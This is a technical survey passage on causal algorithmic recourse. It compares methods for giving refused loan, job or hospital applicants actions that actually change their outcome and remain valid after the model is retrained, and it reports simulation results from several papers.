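The first method uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. Fitting one straight line to salary and savings gives a single prediction of how a pay rise would change savings. A Gaussian process gives many curves that fit the data about equally well, and they differ most where data are sparse. For each feature with known causes, the method assumes that such a curve relates its value to those causes, with normally distributed noise added. It infers the applicant's noise terms, applies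 the action, and follows the effects through the graph. Repeating this with different curves gives a range of possible profiles and scores.

The search then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

average score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score

where 0.5 is the lender's threshold and γ sets the safety margin. If γ is 2 and the score varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average has to reach 0.6.

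The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates how the action would affect people who resemble the applicant in every feature that the action does not change. A neural network learns how each remaining feature is distributed given its direct causes, and the method averages the lender's score over that distribution.

This ignores what the applicant's own record shows about the affected features, such as the salary applicant's extra $2,500 in savings. The method would therefore recommend a larger pay rise than she needs, as Mahajan and colleagues' penalty would. It does account for how much similar people vary, which the penalty does not.

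The researchers tested the methods on a simulated loan problem with seven features. They compared the methods with searches that used the true equations and with two searches that fitted one curve per feature, one by linear regression and the other by the more flexible kernel regression. In the table, validity is judged on the profile that the action produces under the true equations. Effort is the size of the person's own changes, as a percentage of each feature's range.

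| Source of the equations | Logistic regression: valid | Logistic regression: effort | Neural network: valid | Neural network: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 |
| Linear regression | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 |
| Kernel regression | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 11.1 |
| Gaussian processes | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 |

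The correct graph was little help to a designer who trusted one set of fitted equations. When the lender's model was a logistic regression, advice based on linear regression took only about 3% less effort than the true minimum, but the lender would have refused four out of five people who followed it. The Gaussian processes avoided these failures with 14% more effort than the minimum, while averaging over similar people took 50% more.

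A smaller test with three features shows when the second method is worth its higher cost. When the true noise was not additive, which violates the Gaussian processes' assumption, 95% of the advice based on them was valid, compared with 100% for averaging over similar people.

Some of the improvement may come from the safety margin, which the methods with a single fitted curve did not have. Validity fell when the researchers reduced γ, especially for the method that averages over similar people. A designer who relies on actionability and plausibility could also add a margin, but no margin would help a cash-loan applicant who spends every extra unit she earns.

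The researchers did not test non-causal advice, calling such a comparison "neither natural nor straight-forward" because it is unclear whether affected features may change and how much effort holding them fixed should count as. This is a good reason not to compare effort. But they had the true equations, so they could still have counted how many people would be accepted after they made the recommended changes and the other features responded. That count would have measured what a causal graph adds to the stand-ins.

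### Recording people before and after they act

According to the 2020 paper, telling apart two models that agree on all experiments would require seeing the same person both with and without the action, which is impossible. Plečko and colleagues point out that recourse comes close to allowing this comparison, because a refused applicant acts and then applies again. They call such before-and-after records recourse data. In the example with X and W, if noise terms never changed, one returning applicant would show which model is right, because someone who had W = 0.5 before changing X would come back with W = 1.5 under one model and 0.5 under the other.

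In practice, some of the noise changes between applications, as it does for the student who retakes an exam. Plečko and colleagues give that exam a pass mark of 1 and the equation

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

The office hours term is 1 for students who attended and 0 for the rest. The other three terms are unrecorded and normally distributed with variance 1. Suppose a student did not attend and scored 0. If all her noise terms stayed the same, attending would raise her score to 1, and she would pass. But only her ability stays the same, and with new draws of stress and sleep, her chance of passing is one half. If average stress is also one standard deviation higher for resits and average sleep one standard deviation lower, the equation gives her a chance of about 14%.

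Plečko and colleagues state a stability condition that separates the last two cases. Noise terms for features the action does not affect must stay the same. For affected features, the lasting part of the noise, such as ability, must also stay the same. The passing part, such as stress, may take a new value, but only one drawn from the same distribution as before. The condition fails if resits are generally more stressful, or if people improve at a test simply by taking it again.

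If the condition holds, ordinary data show how an affected feature is distributed after the action, given its causes, but not where a particular person will be in that distribution. Plečko and colleagues describe her position by her rank among people with the same values of those causes, and use a parameter τ for how strongly her old rank predicts her new one. At τ = 1 she keeps her rank, at τ = 0 her new rank is random, and at negative values high ranks tend to become low ones.

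This explains the disagreement about X and W. Someone with X = 0 and W = 0.5 has a higher W than 69% of people with X = 0. If she keeps that rank after changing X to 1, her W becomes 1.5. If the ranks reverse, she ranks above only 31% of people with X = 1, and her W stays at 0.5. The first model therefore corresponds to τ = 1 and the second to τ = −1.

A lender without recourse data can try several values of τ and see how much the chance of success changes. With a modest number of before-and-after records, it can estimate τ and test whether this way of linking the ranks fits. If the stability condition fails, it can use a larger set of records to predict each new value directly from the old value and the old and new values of the feature's causes.

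Plečko and colleagues tried the first approach on real home-equity credit data, but they had to simulate the before-and-after records for the other two. In one simulation everyone's rank rose after acting, which breaks the stability condition. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after records, their test usually detected this violation. Predicting the new values directly came closer to the true results here than the method based on τ.

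Recourse data have a built-in bias because only refused people have a reason to act. The methods allow for this bias, and for differences in who acts if those differences depend only on recorded features. They do not cover the case where more motivated applicants are both more likely to act and more likely to succeed. The designer still needs a causal graph without hidden common causes. The earliest applicants also have to act on advice whose effects the lender has not yet measured.

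### When the data fit several graphs

In November 2026, Li and colleagues dropped the assumption that the designer knows the graph. Their method starts from a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that link the same pairs of features but differ in the direction of some arrows. All the graphs in the set imply the same statistical independences, so observed independences cannot determine which one is correct.

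In Li and colleagues' mortgage example, the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each possible graph fails under the other, but setting both features works under both. When the applicant sets both features herself, their usual causes no longer determine them, so the direction of the arrow between savings and debt doesn't matter. Li and colleagues describe setting both as slightly harder than the easiest action under either graph.

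By the same reasoning, a counterfactual explanation is causally sound if it is read as an instruction to set every feature that the lender's model uses. An applicant who follows the whole instruction reaches the promised profile under any graph and any equations, even if hidden common causes link the features. But she must also hold fixed the features that the explanation leaves unchanged, so she needs direct control over every feature the model uses.

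Without that control, there may be no action that works under every graph. Suppose the lender looks only at debt and the applicant can change only her savings. She may be able to qualify if savings reduce debt, but if debt prevents saving, changing her savings will not affect her debt. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the data do not determine the direction of the arrow between the only feature a person can change and the one the lender uses.

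They developed two searches, which both fit Gaussian processes for every candidate graph and use the same kind of safety margin as the 2020 method. Worst-Case Recourse accepts an action only if it passes under all the graphs. Graph-Weighted Recourse gives each graph a weight and accepts an action only if the graphs under which it passes make up at least a certain share of the total weight.

The hardest test used simulated chains of 20 features, in which each feature affects the next. The data fit 20 graphs, one for each feature at which the chain could start. People could increase only the first feature, the last, or both. Li and colleagues gave all graphs equal weight and set the required share at 80%. They also ran a search that picked one graph at random for each person. The table gives results for 1,000 refused people.

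| Search | Offered advice | Accepted after acting | Refused after acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 | 90 |
| At least 16 of 20 graphs | 436 | 184 | 252 |
| One graph chosen at random | 433 | 181 | 252 |

Relaxing the requirement gave 95 more people advice, but 67 fewer would have succeeded by following it. In this test, the relaxed search was hardly better than guessing the graph. The 80% rule lets an action fail under four graphs, and one of these may be the true graph. The search also picks the action that takes the least effort, so it tends to leave out the graphs under which success takes the most effort. For the 341 people who got advice from both searches, the relaxed advice took 23% less effort on average, but for many of them it replaced advice that would have worked with advice that would not.

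The actions chosen by the strict search also failed for 90 people, even though the true graph was always among the candidates. Each set of equations was fitted to only 128 observations. In separate runs with known equations, every action that passed under all the graphs succeeded, so these failures probably come from the fitted equations and from the random sampling that the search uses to check actions.

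With three features, the data fit six graphs, and considering all six was clearly worthwhile. The strict search found advice for 906 of 1,000 people, and 896 of them would have succeeded. Searching with one randomly chosen graph found advice for 945, but only 557 would have succeeded. The strict advice required roughly a tenth more effort.

Checking every graph becomes impractical when many arrows are uncertain, because the number of graphs can grow exponentially. Li and colleagues also take the set of candidates as given and assume there are no hidden common causes. If the true graph is not in the set, an action that passes under every candidate is not guaranteed to work.

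### Predicting without a supplied graph

For *CAFE*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated many artificial causal models and computed each simulated person's outcome before and after an action. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the outcome after the action. For a new problem, the network takes a dataset, one person's record and a proposed action, and returns a probability distribution for that person's outcome. It needs no further training and no causal graph or list of possible graphs.

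The theory behind CAFE replaces the graph with other assumptions. There must be no causal cycles, and the data must include every relevant variable, which rules out hidden common causes. Each variable must equal a function of its causes plus independent noise. The functions must be continuous and the averages finite. After the action, the causes' values must stay within the range that the data cover, which can fail when an action takes someone far from existing profiles.

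Under these assumptions, each graph that fits the data gives one answer for each person. Sometimes only one graph fits, for example because the relations are nonlinear. When several fit, the correct result is a mixture of their answers, weighted by each graph's probability.

Han and colleagues illustrate this with three normally distributed variables. Each has a variance of 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Six graphs fit the data equally well. If the person raises one variable by an amount δ, a second variable, the outcome, has three possible changes:

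- With probability 1/2, it does not change.
- With probability 1/3, it rises by δ/2.
- With probability 1/6, it rises by δ/3.

Now suppose she needs the outcome to rise by 1. A method such as DEAR, which uses the regression slope of 0.5, would recommend raising the variable she controls by 2, but this works with a probability of only one third. A rise of 3 works with a probability of one half, and no larger rise improves her chances. She could use these probabilities to decide whether the attempt is worthwhile, whereas a single recommended figure would not show her the risk.

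With 1,000 observations, CAFE's predictions came close to the correct mixture. It had the lowest error among eight methods on six of seven artificial datasets where the data determine the graph. Han and colleagues also tested it on simulated systems that may violate its assumptions, including a production line for hydraulic parts with 104 unrecorded variables. For one change in the force of a press, CAFE correctly predicted whether a part would pass inspection for about 98% of parts, compared with 93% to 94% for simply predicting no change. For a larger change, predicting no change was right at most 12% of the time, while CAFE and one of the other methods were right every time.

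These tests are promising, but none involves recourse. CAFE predicts one outcome under one given action, so a lender would still have to search over the actions open to an applicant and decide what probability of success to require. Good predictions on a simulated production line are also weak evidence that CAFE would predict well for loan applicants, whose family wealth or health may affect several recorded features.

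### The value of one arrow

A designer who doesn't know the whole graph may still know part of it, such as that higher income leads to higher savings. Li and colleagues' loan tests show how much one such fact can help. They used the seven-feature loan problem from 2020 and treated two arrows as uncertain, one between education and income and the other between loan amount and duration. In half of the tests, they also left open whether income affects savings or savings affect income. Each person could increase only one feature. The table shows the results of the strict search for 1,000 refused applicants.

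| Direction between income and savings | Direct changes to savings | Offered advice | Accepted after acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Allowed | 937 | 925 |
| Unknown | Allowed | 922 | 921 |
| Known | Not allowed | 200 | 186 |
| Unknown | Not allowed | 19 | 17 |

Knowing the direction raised the number of successes from 17 to 186 when applicants could not change their savings directly, but hardly mattered when they could. Neither a plausibility requirement nor a hand-written rule that only filters finished profiles could have used the direction to predict how much a pay rise adds to savings.

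Relaxing the requirement also helped here, unlike in the 20-feature test. When the direction was unknown and savings could not be changed directly, Li and colleagues required an action to pass under only four of the eight graphs. The search then found advice for 202 people, of whom 186 would have succeeded. However, income affects savings in exactly four of the graphs, including the true one, and requiring a fifth graph reduced the number of people with advice to 31. Much of the advice under the four-graph requirement therefore seems to have relied on the assumption that income affects savings, which happened to be correct.

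Favoring a wrong graph can be worse than weighting all the possible graphs equally. In another test with 500 people, Li and colleagues gave 80% of the weight to a false graph, chosen because it exaggerated the effects of the available actions. This raised the number of people offered advice from 205 under equal weights to 258, but reduced the number who would have succeeded from 162 to 38.

The stand-ins carry this risk too. A designer who treats the features as independent has also chosen a graph, one with no arrows between features. If salary and savings are correlated, that graph can be right only if hidden common causes explain the whole correlation. So the objection that nobody has the necessary causal knowledge also applies to this assumption.

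With partial causal knowledge, a designer can choose actions that succeed under every possibility she considers plausible, or tell an applicant that she has found none. Many applicants then have to make more effort, and others get no advice, as happened to 659 of the 1,000 people in the 20-feature test. None of these experiments tested actionability and plausibility alone under the same true equations, so it is still unclear how many more people would succeed with partial causal knowledge.

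## A job applicant's GitHub activity: changing the prediction without changing the qualification

In their tests, Li and colleagues counted an action as successful if the lender accepted the applicant afterwards. They did not consider whether she had become more likely to repay, because their causal models include the features but not the outcome that the lender wants to predict.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this omission matters. A company uses a model to decide whom to interview for a software engineering job. In its past records, people who got interviews often had a master's degree in the subject or, if they were self-taught, a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A rejected applicant might therefore be told to earn the degree or to make regular commits, which are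 saved changes to code. The degree would teach her software engineering, but the commits might teach her nothing, because tools can generate them automatically every day.

In the causal graph for this example, the degree is a cause of skill, which is the outcome, and GitHub activity is an effect of skill.

### Advice that meets both requirements

The advice to commit more often is actionable, since anyone can do it. The resulting profile is also plausible, because the company has interviewed many people with no degree and a busy GitHub page.

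An invented example shows why neither actionability nor plausibility can detect the problem. Suppose that 100 applicants have no degree and 40 of them are active on GitHub. Of the active applicants, 32 are qualified, compared with 6 of the other 60. The model accepts anyone whose estimated chance of being qualified is at least 50%, so it accepts the active applicants, at 80%, and refuses the inactive ones, at 10%. If an inactive applicant installs a tool that makes commits for her, the model puts her chance at 80% and accepts her, although her real chance is still 10%.

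Suppose instead that people become skilled by writing public code, and that nothing else links activity to skill. The 100 records could be the same, but becoming active would raise her chance to 80%. The permitted changes A(x), the plausible profiles P and the model's decisions are identical in both worlds, so a search that uses them gives the same advice in both. Comparing her only with people who turned out to be qualified would not help, because her new profile resembles theirs in either case.

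The literature calls a change in the real outcome improvement, and calls it gaming when someone changes the prediction but not the outcome.

A causal model of the features also fails to distinguish changing the prediction from changing the qualification. GitHub activity affects no other feature, so by the theorem of Karimi and colleagues, an applicant who raises it ends up with exactly the profile described in the recommendation. A search using the causal model would also select making more commits over earning a degree, because commits take far less effort.

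### Three objectives

Let h be the model's decision and Y the real outcome, with Y = 1 for a qualified applicant. Let x(a) and Y(a) be the applicant's profile and outcome after an action a, and let t be the required confidence. The probabilities are conditional on her present profile.

| Method | Search | Likely advice in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | minimise cost(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = 1 | Make more commits |
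| Causal recourse | minimise cost(x, a) subject to P(h(x(a)) = 1) ≥ t | Make more commits |
| Improvement-focused recourse | minimise cost(x, a) subject to P(Y(a) = 1) ≥ t | Earn the degree |

Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse are meant to change the model's decision, while improvement-focused recourse is meant to improve the actual outcome. The latter needs a causal model that includes the outcome, and it can ignore any feature that does not affect the outcome.

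### Treating symptoms to pass an infection screen

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) proposed this third objective in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. In their main example, which uses deliberately extreme numbers, a hospital admits visitors who have no recent test if a model predicts that they are free of Covid. Half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of these, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated visitors, and symptoms match infection in 95% of cases.

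They fitted a logistic regression to 2,000 simulated visitors. Later they refitted it to equal numbers of old records and records of people who had followed its advice. The weights they report give these probabilities of being free of Covid:

| Vaccinated | Symptoms | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 1% | 1% |
| No | No | 69% | 18% |
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 33% |
| Yes | No | 99% | 93% |

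With a threshold of 50%, the original model admits everyone without symptoms. The example assigns a cost of 0.1 to suppressing symptoms and 0.5 to vaccination, so causal recourse recommends that every refused visitor suppress their symptoms, for instance with cough drops. The model then admits them all, although about 95% of them are infected.

The retrained model rejects unvaccinated visitors whether or not they have symptoms. Under the example's equations, about 13% of the visitors who followed the advice were vaccinated, so the other 87% would no longer get in.

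An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms has about a 0.5% chance of being free of Covid, and cough drops don't change that. Vaccination would raise the chance to over 99%, if we ignore timing and assume she was vaccinated before exposure. It would also remove her symptoms, so she would be admitted under both versions of the model.

The method calculates such probabilities by abduction, action and prediction. Nobody knows a refused person's true outcome, so the method carries out these steps for both possible outcomes and weights the results by each outcome's probability given her features.

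This requires the full equations. A second version requires only the causal graph and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. It averages over similar people, as the 2020 method for unknown equations does. In the hospital example, vaccination affects every other feature, so this version gives the figure for all visitors, which is 91%.

König and colleagues also show how a promise of improvement can become a promise of acceptance. If the model's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement γ, and the model accepts scores above a threshold c, then

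probability of acceptance ≥ (γ − c) / (1 − c)

With γ = 0.95 and c = 0.5, at least 90% of people who follow the advice get accepted. For the version that uses only the graph, an ideal model trained on the original data satisfies the condition, as long as the new profiles stay within the range of those data. For the version with full equations, the decision-maker may need a special model that also uses the person's old profile and her action.

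### How much improvement costs

The 2022 experiments simulated people using known equations. The programming data are modelled on GitHub profiles, and the Covid data on a real screening tool. The table compares causal recourse with improvement-focused recourse (ICR), both using the full equations and a required confidence of 90%.

| Data | Improved: causal | Improved: ICR | Accepted: causal | Accepted: ICR | Cost: causal | Cost: ICR |
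|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 47% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Three features, one an effect | 24% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Programming skill | 0% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 0.1 | 10.4 |
| Covid | 0% | 89% | 100% | 89% | 0.6 | 1.6 |

On the programming data, causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, and none of the people who followed it became qualified. Becoming qualified took about a hundred times as much effort. That ratio depends on the effort values the researchers assumed, which were 0.0001 for a commit and 5 for a unit of experience or education.

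When all three features were causes of the outcome, nobody could game the model, but causal recourse still led to improvement for fewer than half of the people. This is because causal recourse recommends only enough change for the model to accept a person, and the model accepts at a predicted probability of 50%.

König and colleagues also tested the advice on models refitted to the same kind of data, without records of people who had acted on it. They conclude that such models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice aimed at acceptance, but their figures are less severe. At the same 90% confidence, the refitted models accepted 70% to 72% of people who had followed causal recourse on three of the datasets, and nearly everyone on the Covid data. For improvement-focused recourse, the range was 89% to 100%.

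### When many people follow the advice

A larger change can come from the advice itself. If many refused applicants act on it and reapply, their records enter the training data. König and colleagues describe the new data in their 2025 paper as a mixture:

new data = α · original data + (1 − α) · returning applicants

They call advice performatively valid if, for every value of α, an ideal model trained on this mixture still accepts every profile the old model accepted.

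With the invented numbers, the advice to make commits fails this test. If all 60 inactive applicants install the tool, there are 100 active applicants without a degree, and 38 of them are qualified. The retrained model refuses all 100, including the 32 self-taught programmers whose activity was genuine and who never needed advice. It also refuses every active applicant without a degree if more than half of the 60 follow the advice, provided those who do are typical of the group.

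The central result gives a condition that prevents this. Let A be the action that a person takes on the model's advice, which is "do nothing" for people it has accepted. Then

A ⫫ Y(A) | X(A)  ⇒  h_new(x) ≥ h(x) for every profile x

where X(A) and Y(A) are the features and the outcome after the action, h_new is the retrained model's decision, and ⫫ means "is independent of". In words, suppose we know someone's new profile. If learning what she did to get it tells us nothing more about whether she is qualified, then retraining does not withdraw any acceptance. Automated commits violate the condition. Among applicants with no degree and a busy GitHub page, those who used the tool have a 10% chance of being qualified, and the rest have an 80% chance.

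König and colleagues then prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can be self-defeating only if it recommends acting on effects of the outcome or depends on such effects.

### Acting on effects

Another of their examples involves a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside. Staff decide from a long-term score, c, and a short examination of the day's mood, e, where higher values mean the patient is safer. The model grants permission if c + e is at least 0. A patient with c = −1 and e = 0 can get permission by giving more cheerful answers that raise e to 1. The model then predicts a 50% chance that the patient is safe. If the mood on the new day is unrelated to the mood on the old one, the real chance is about 16%, because the rehearsed answers carry no information, leaving only c to predict safety. When patients do this and the facility retrains the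 model, the new model rejects everyone with c below 0 who reached the threshold this way.

### Choosing advice in light of effects

Advice to act on a real cause can also fail. In a modified hiring example, applicants differ in an unrecorded trait, autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant without a degree is qualified if her autonomy exceeds 0.55, and a degree lowers that threshold to 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified.

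The model refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of at most 0.55. Suppose they all earn a degree. Those between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18% of them. Among people who already had a degree, 55% are qualified. If the newcomers make up a fifth of all degree holders, the share becomes

0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 55% = 47.6%

and the retrained model refuses everyone with a degree.

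The degree does cause qualification here. But inactivity on GitHub indicated low autonomy, and the model used that inactivity to select who would get the advice. Once these people have a degree, their GitHub activity no longer distinguishes them from other graduates.

Improvement-focused recourse with the full equations would calculate the 18% and, at a required confidence of 50%, would not recommend the degree. More designers could use the version that requires only the graph, but it would recommend the degree because it averages over all applicants and gets 55%.

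König and colleagues give two conditions under which avoiding actions on effects is enough:

- The noise terms behind the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh before the second decision, as the weather and the choice of examination questions might be at the psychiatric facility. The old profile then reveals nothing about the new noise.
- The noise terms stay the same, and the features reveal the same combination of them before and after the action. For example, if skill = degree + U₁ and activity = skill + U₂, then activity − degree = U₁ + U₂ at both times. Knowing which advice a person followed adds nothing to that.

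Simple additive and multiplicative equations meet the second condition. The modified hiring example does not, because GitHub activity is informative about autonomy only among people without a degree.

### Acceptance before and after retraining

The 2025 experiments used five artificial datasets and one based on college students' first-year grades, to which the researchers fitted a linear causal model. Each dataset had one cause and one effect of the outcome, and an outcome at or above the median counted as good. The researchers generated advice for 5,000 refused people in each artificial dataset and 1,000 in the grades data. They computed the true results from the causal equations, keeping each person's noise terms unchanged. They then trained a new model on data, one third of which came from people who had acted on the advice.

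The table shows how the share of these people whom the model accepted changed after retraining, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse each had a version with the full equations and one with only the graph.

| Data | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse, equations | Causal recourse, graph | Improvement-focused, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
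| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| First-year grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

The researchers report only these changes, not the rates themselves. But in their simulations, people who follow a counterfactual explanation set every feature to the value it specifies, so the original model should accept essentially all of them. This implies that acceptance in the grades data fell from about 100% to about 19%.

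In the nonlinear multiplicative data, the average chance of a good outcome at the new profiles fell by 12 to 16 points for the two methods that aim at acceptance. Few of these profiles dropped below the threshold, so most people stayed accepted, which shows that a misleading pattern in the data does not always change decisions.

Improvement-focused recourse lost no acceptances, even in the three artificial datasets that the theory does not cover. In the cubic data, the version with full equations changed the relation between profile and outcome, but in the applicants' favour.

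The sizes of the declines depend on the researchers' decision to make the effect easier to change than the cause, which led methods aimed at acceptance to always change the effect. The experiments therefore show what happens when gaming is the easier option, but not how often it is easier. The researchers also gave the causal methods correct causal knowledge, so the experiments do not show how improvement-focused advice performs when a designer mistakes an effect for a cause.

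### Reasons to settle for acceptance

A refused applicant may want only the interview. One person's commits hardly change the training data, and if the company seldom retrains its model, she may have the job before adding commits stops working. König and colleagues reply in the 2022 paper that a company which guarantees acceptance to applicants who follow advice to add commits binds itself to wrong decisions, while one that gives no guarantee leaves applicants to bear the risk that the advice will fail.

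That reply is weaker when the model was wrong about the applicant. In the invented numbers, 6 of the 60 inactive applicants are already qualified, so adding commits would correct the model's mistake about them. Improvement-focused recourse does not distinguish them from the other 54, so it would recommend a degree they don't need. The 2022 paper accepts that gaming may be justified if a model serves a morally questionable purpose. It also recommends a separate explanation for people who want to contest a decision, such as a woman kept out of an event because of a model's spurious association between her country of origin and Covid.

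When places are limited, becoming better qualified doesn't guarantee success either. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) point out in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that the threshold may rise if many applicants improve.

A company could also change the model. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) studies classifiers that use only causes of the outcome, so that applicants gain nothing by working on other features. But effects of the outcome often predict it very well. In the hospital example, symptoms correctly predict whether a visitor is infected in 95% of cases, and vaccination status does so in 91%. A model without symptoms would therefore make more mistakes about visitors who haven't tried to influence it.

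Avasarala and colleagues keep all the features and look for a stable model, one that stays the same when the lender retrains it on the data that its own advice produces. In their simulated loan data, repeated retraining reached a stable model when people responded weakly to the advice, but not when they responded strongly. In the Taiwanese credit data, it reached one at every response strength they tried. Their proof covers only responses far weaker than any in the experiments, and the method requires knowing how each action affects both the outcome and the other features.

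All these remedies need to know what causes the outcome, which the records alone may not show.

### Labelling each feature as a cause or an effect

A designer without a causal model could still label each feature as a cause of the outcome or not, and permit changes only to causes. This would add one entry per feature to an ordinary list of permitted changes. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a similar distinction between causal features and "proxy" features, which cannot change the outcome, in research on how people respond to models. The 2021 paper by König and colleagues proposes the corresponding rule for recourse and calls it effective actionable recourse.

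Although the label contains little causal information, it would rule out both automated commits and cough drops, which removes one of the two ways in which advice defeats itself. If there are no hidden common causes and either of the two noise conditions holds, the theory guarantees that the remaining advice is performatively valid.

The labels should include a category for features that are neither causes nor effects. The 2021 paper gives the example of an insurer whose model associates minivans with low risk because cautious drivers tend to choose them. Buying a minivan does not make anyone drive more cautiously. A designer who excluded only effects would still allow the advice to buy one, so the useful distinction is between causes and all other features.

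Labelling the permitted changes does not remove the other source of failure. In the modified hiring example, the degree is correctly labelled as a cause, but the advice still fails because the model used GitHub activity to decide whom to refuse. If neither noise condition holds, the theorem guarantees validity only if the designer also keeps effects out of both the model and the choice of advice, which reduces accuracy.

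A label also doesn't include the size of an effect. In the 2022 test where every feature was a cause, the label would have excluded no features, and causal recourse led to improvement for only 47% of people. Performative validity doesn't require a higher rate, because it depends on whether the model keeps accepting a profile, not on how many of the people who reach it are qualified. The label also doesn't describe how features affect each other, so advice to raise income could still fail because spending rises too.

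Some features also can't be given a single label, because people can change them in different ways. An applicant who raises her commit count by working on a demanding project may well become a better programmer, while one who raises it by installing a tool will not. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) gives a medical example in which the label is correct, but the designer may still not want to encourage every way of changing the feature. High cholesterol is a cause of illness, and a patient can lower it with medication or a better diet. Both count as improvement, but the medication may have significant side effects.
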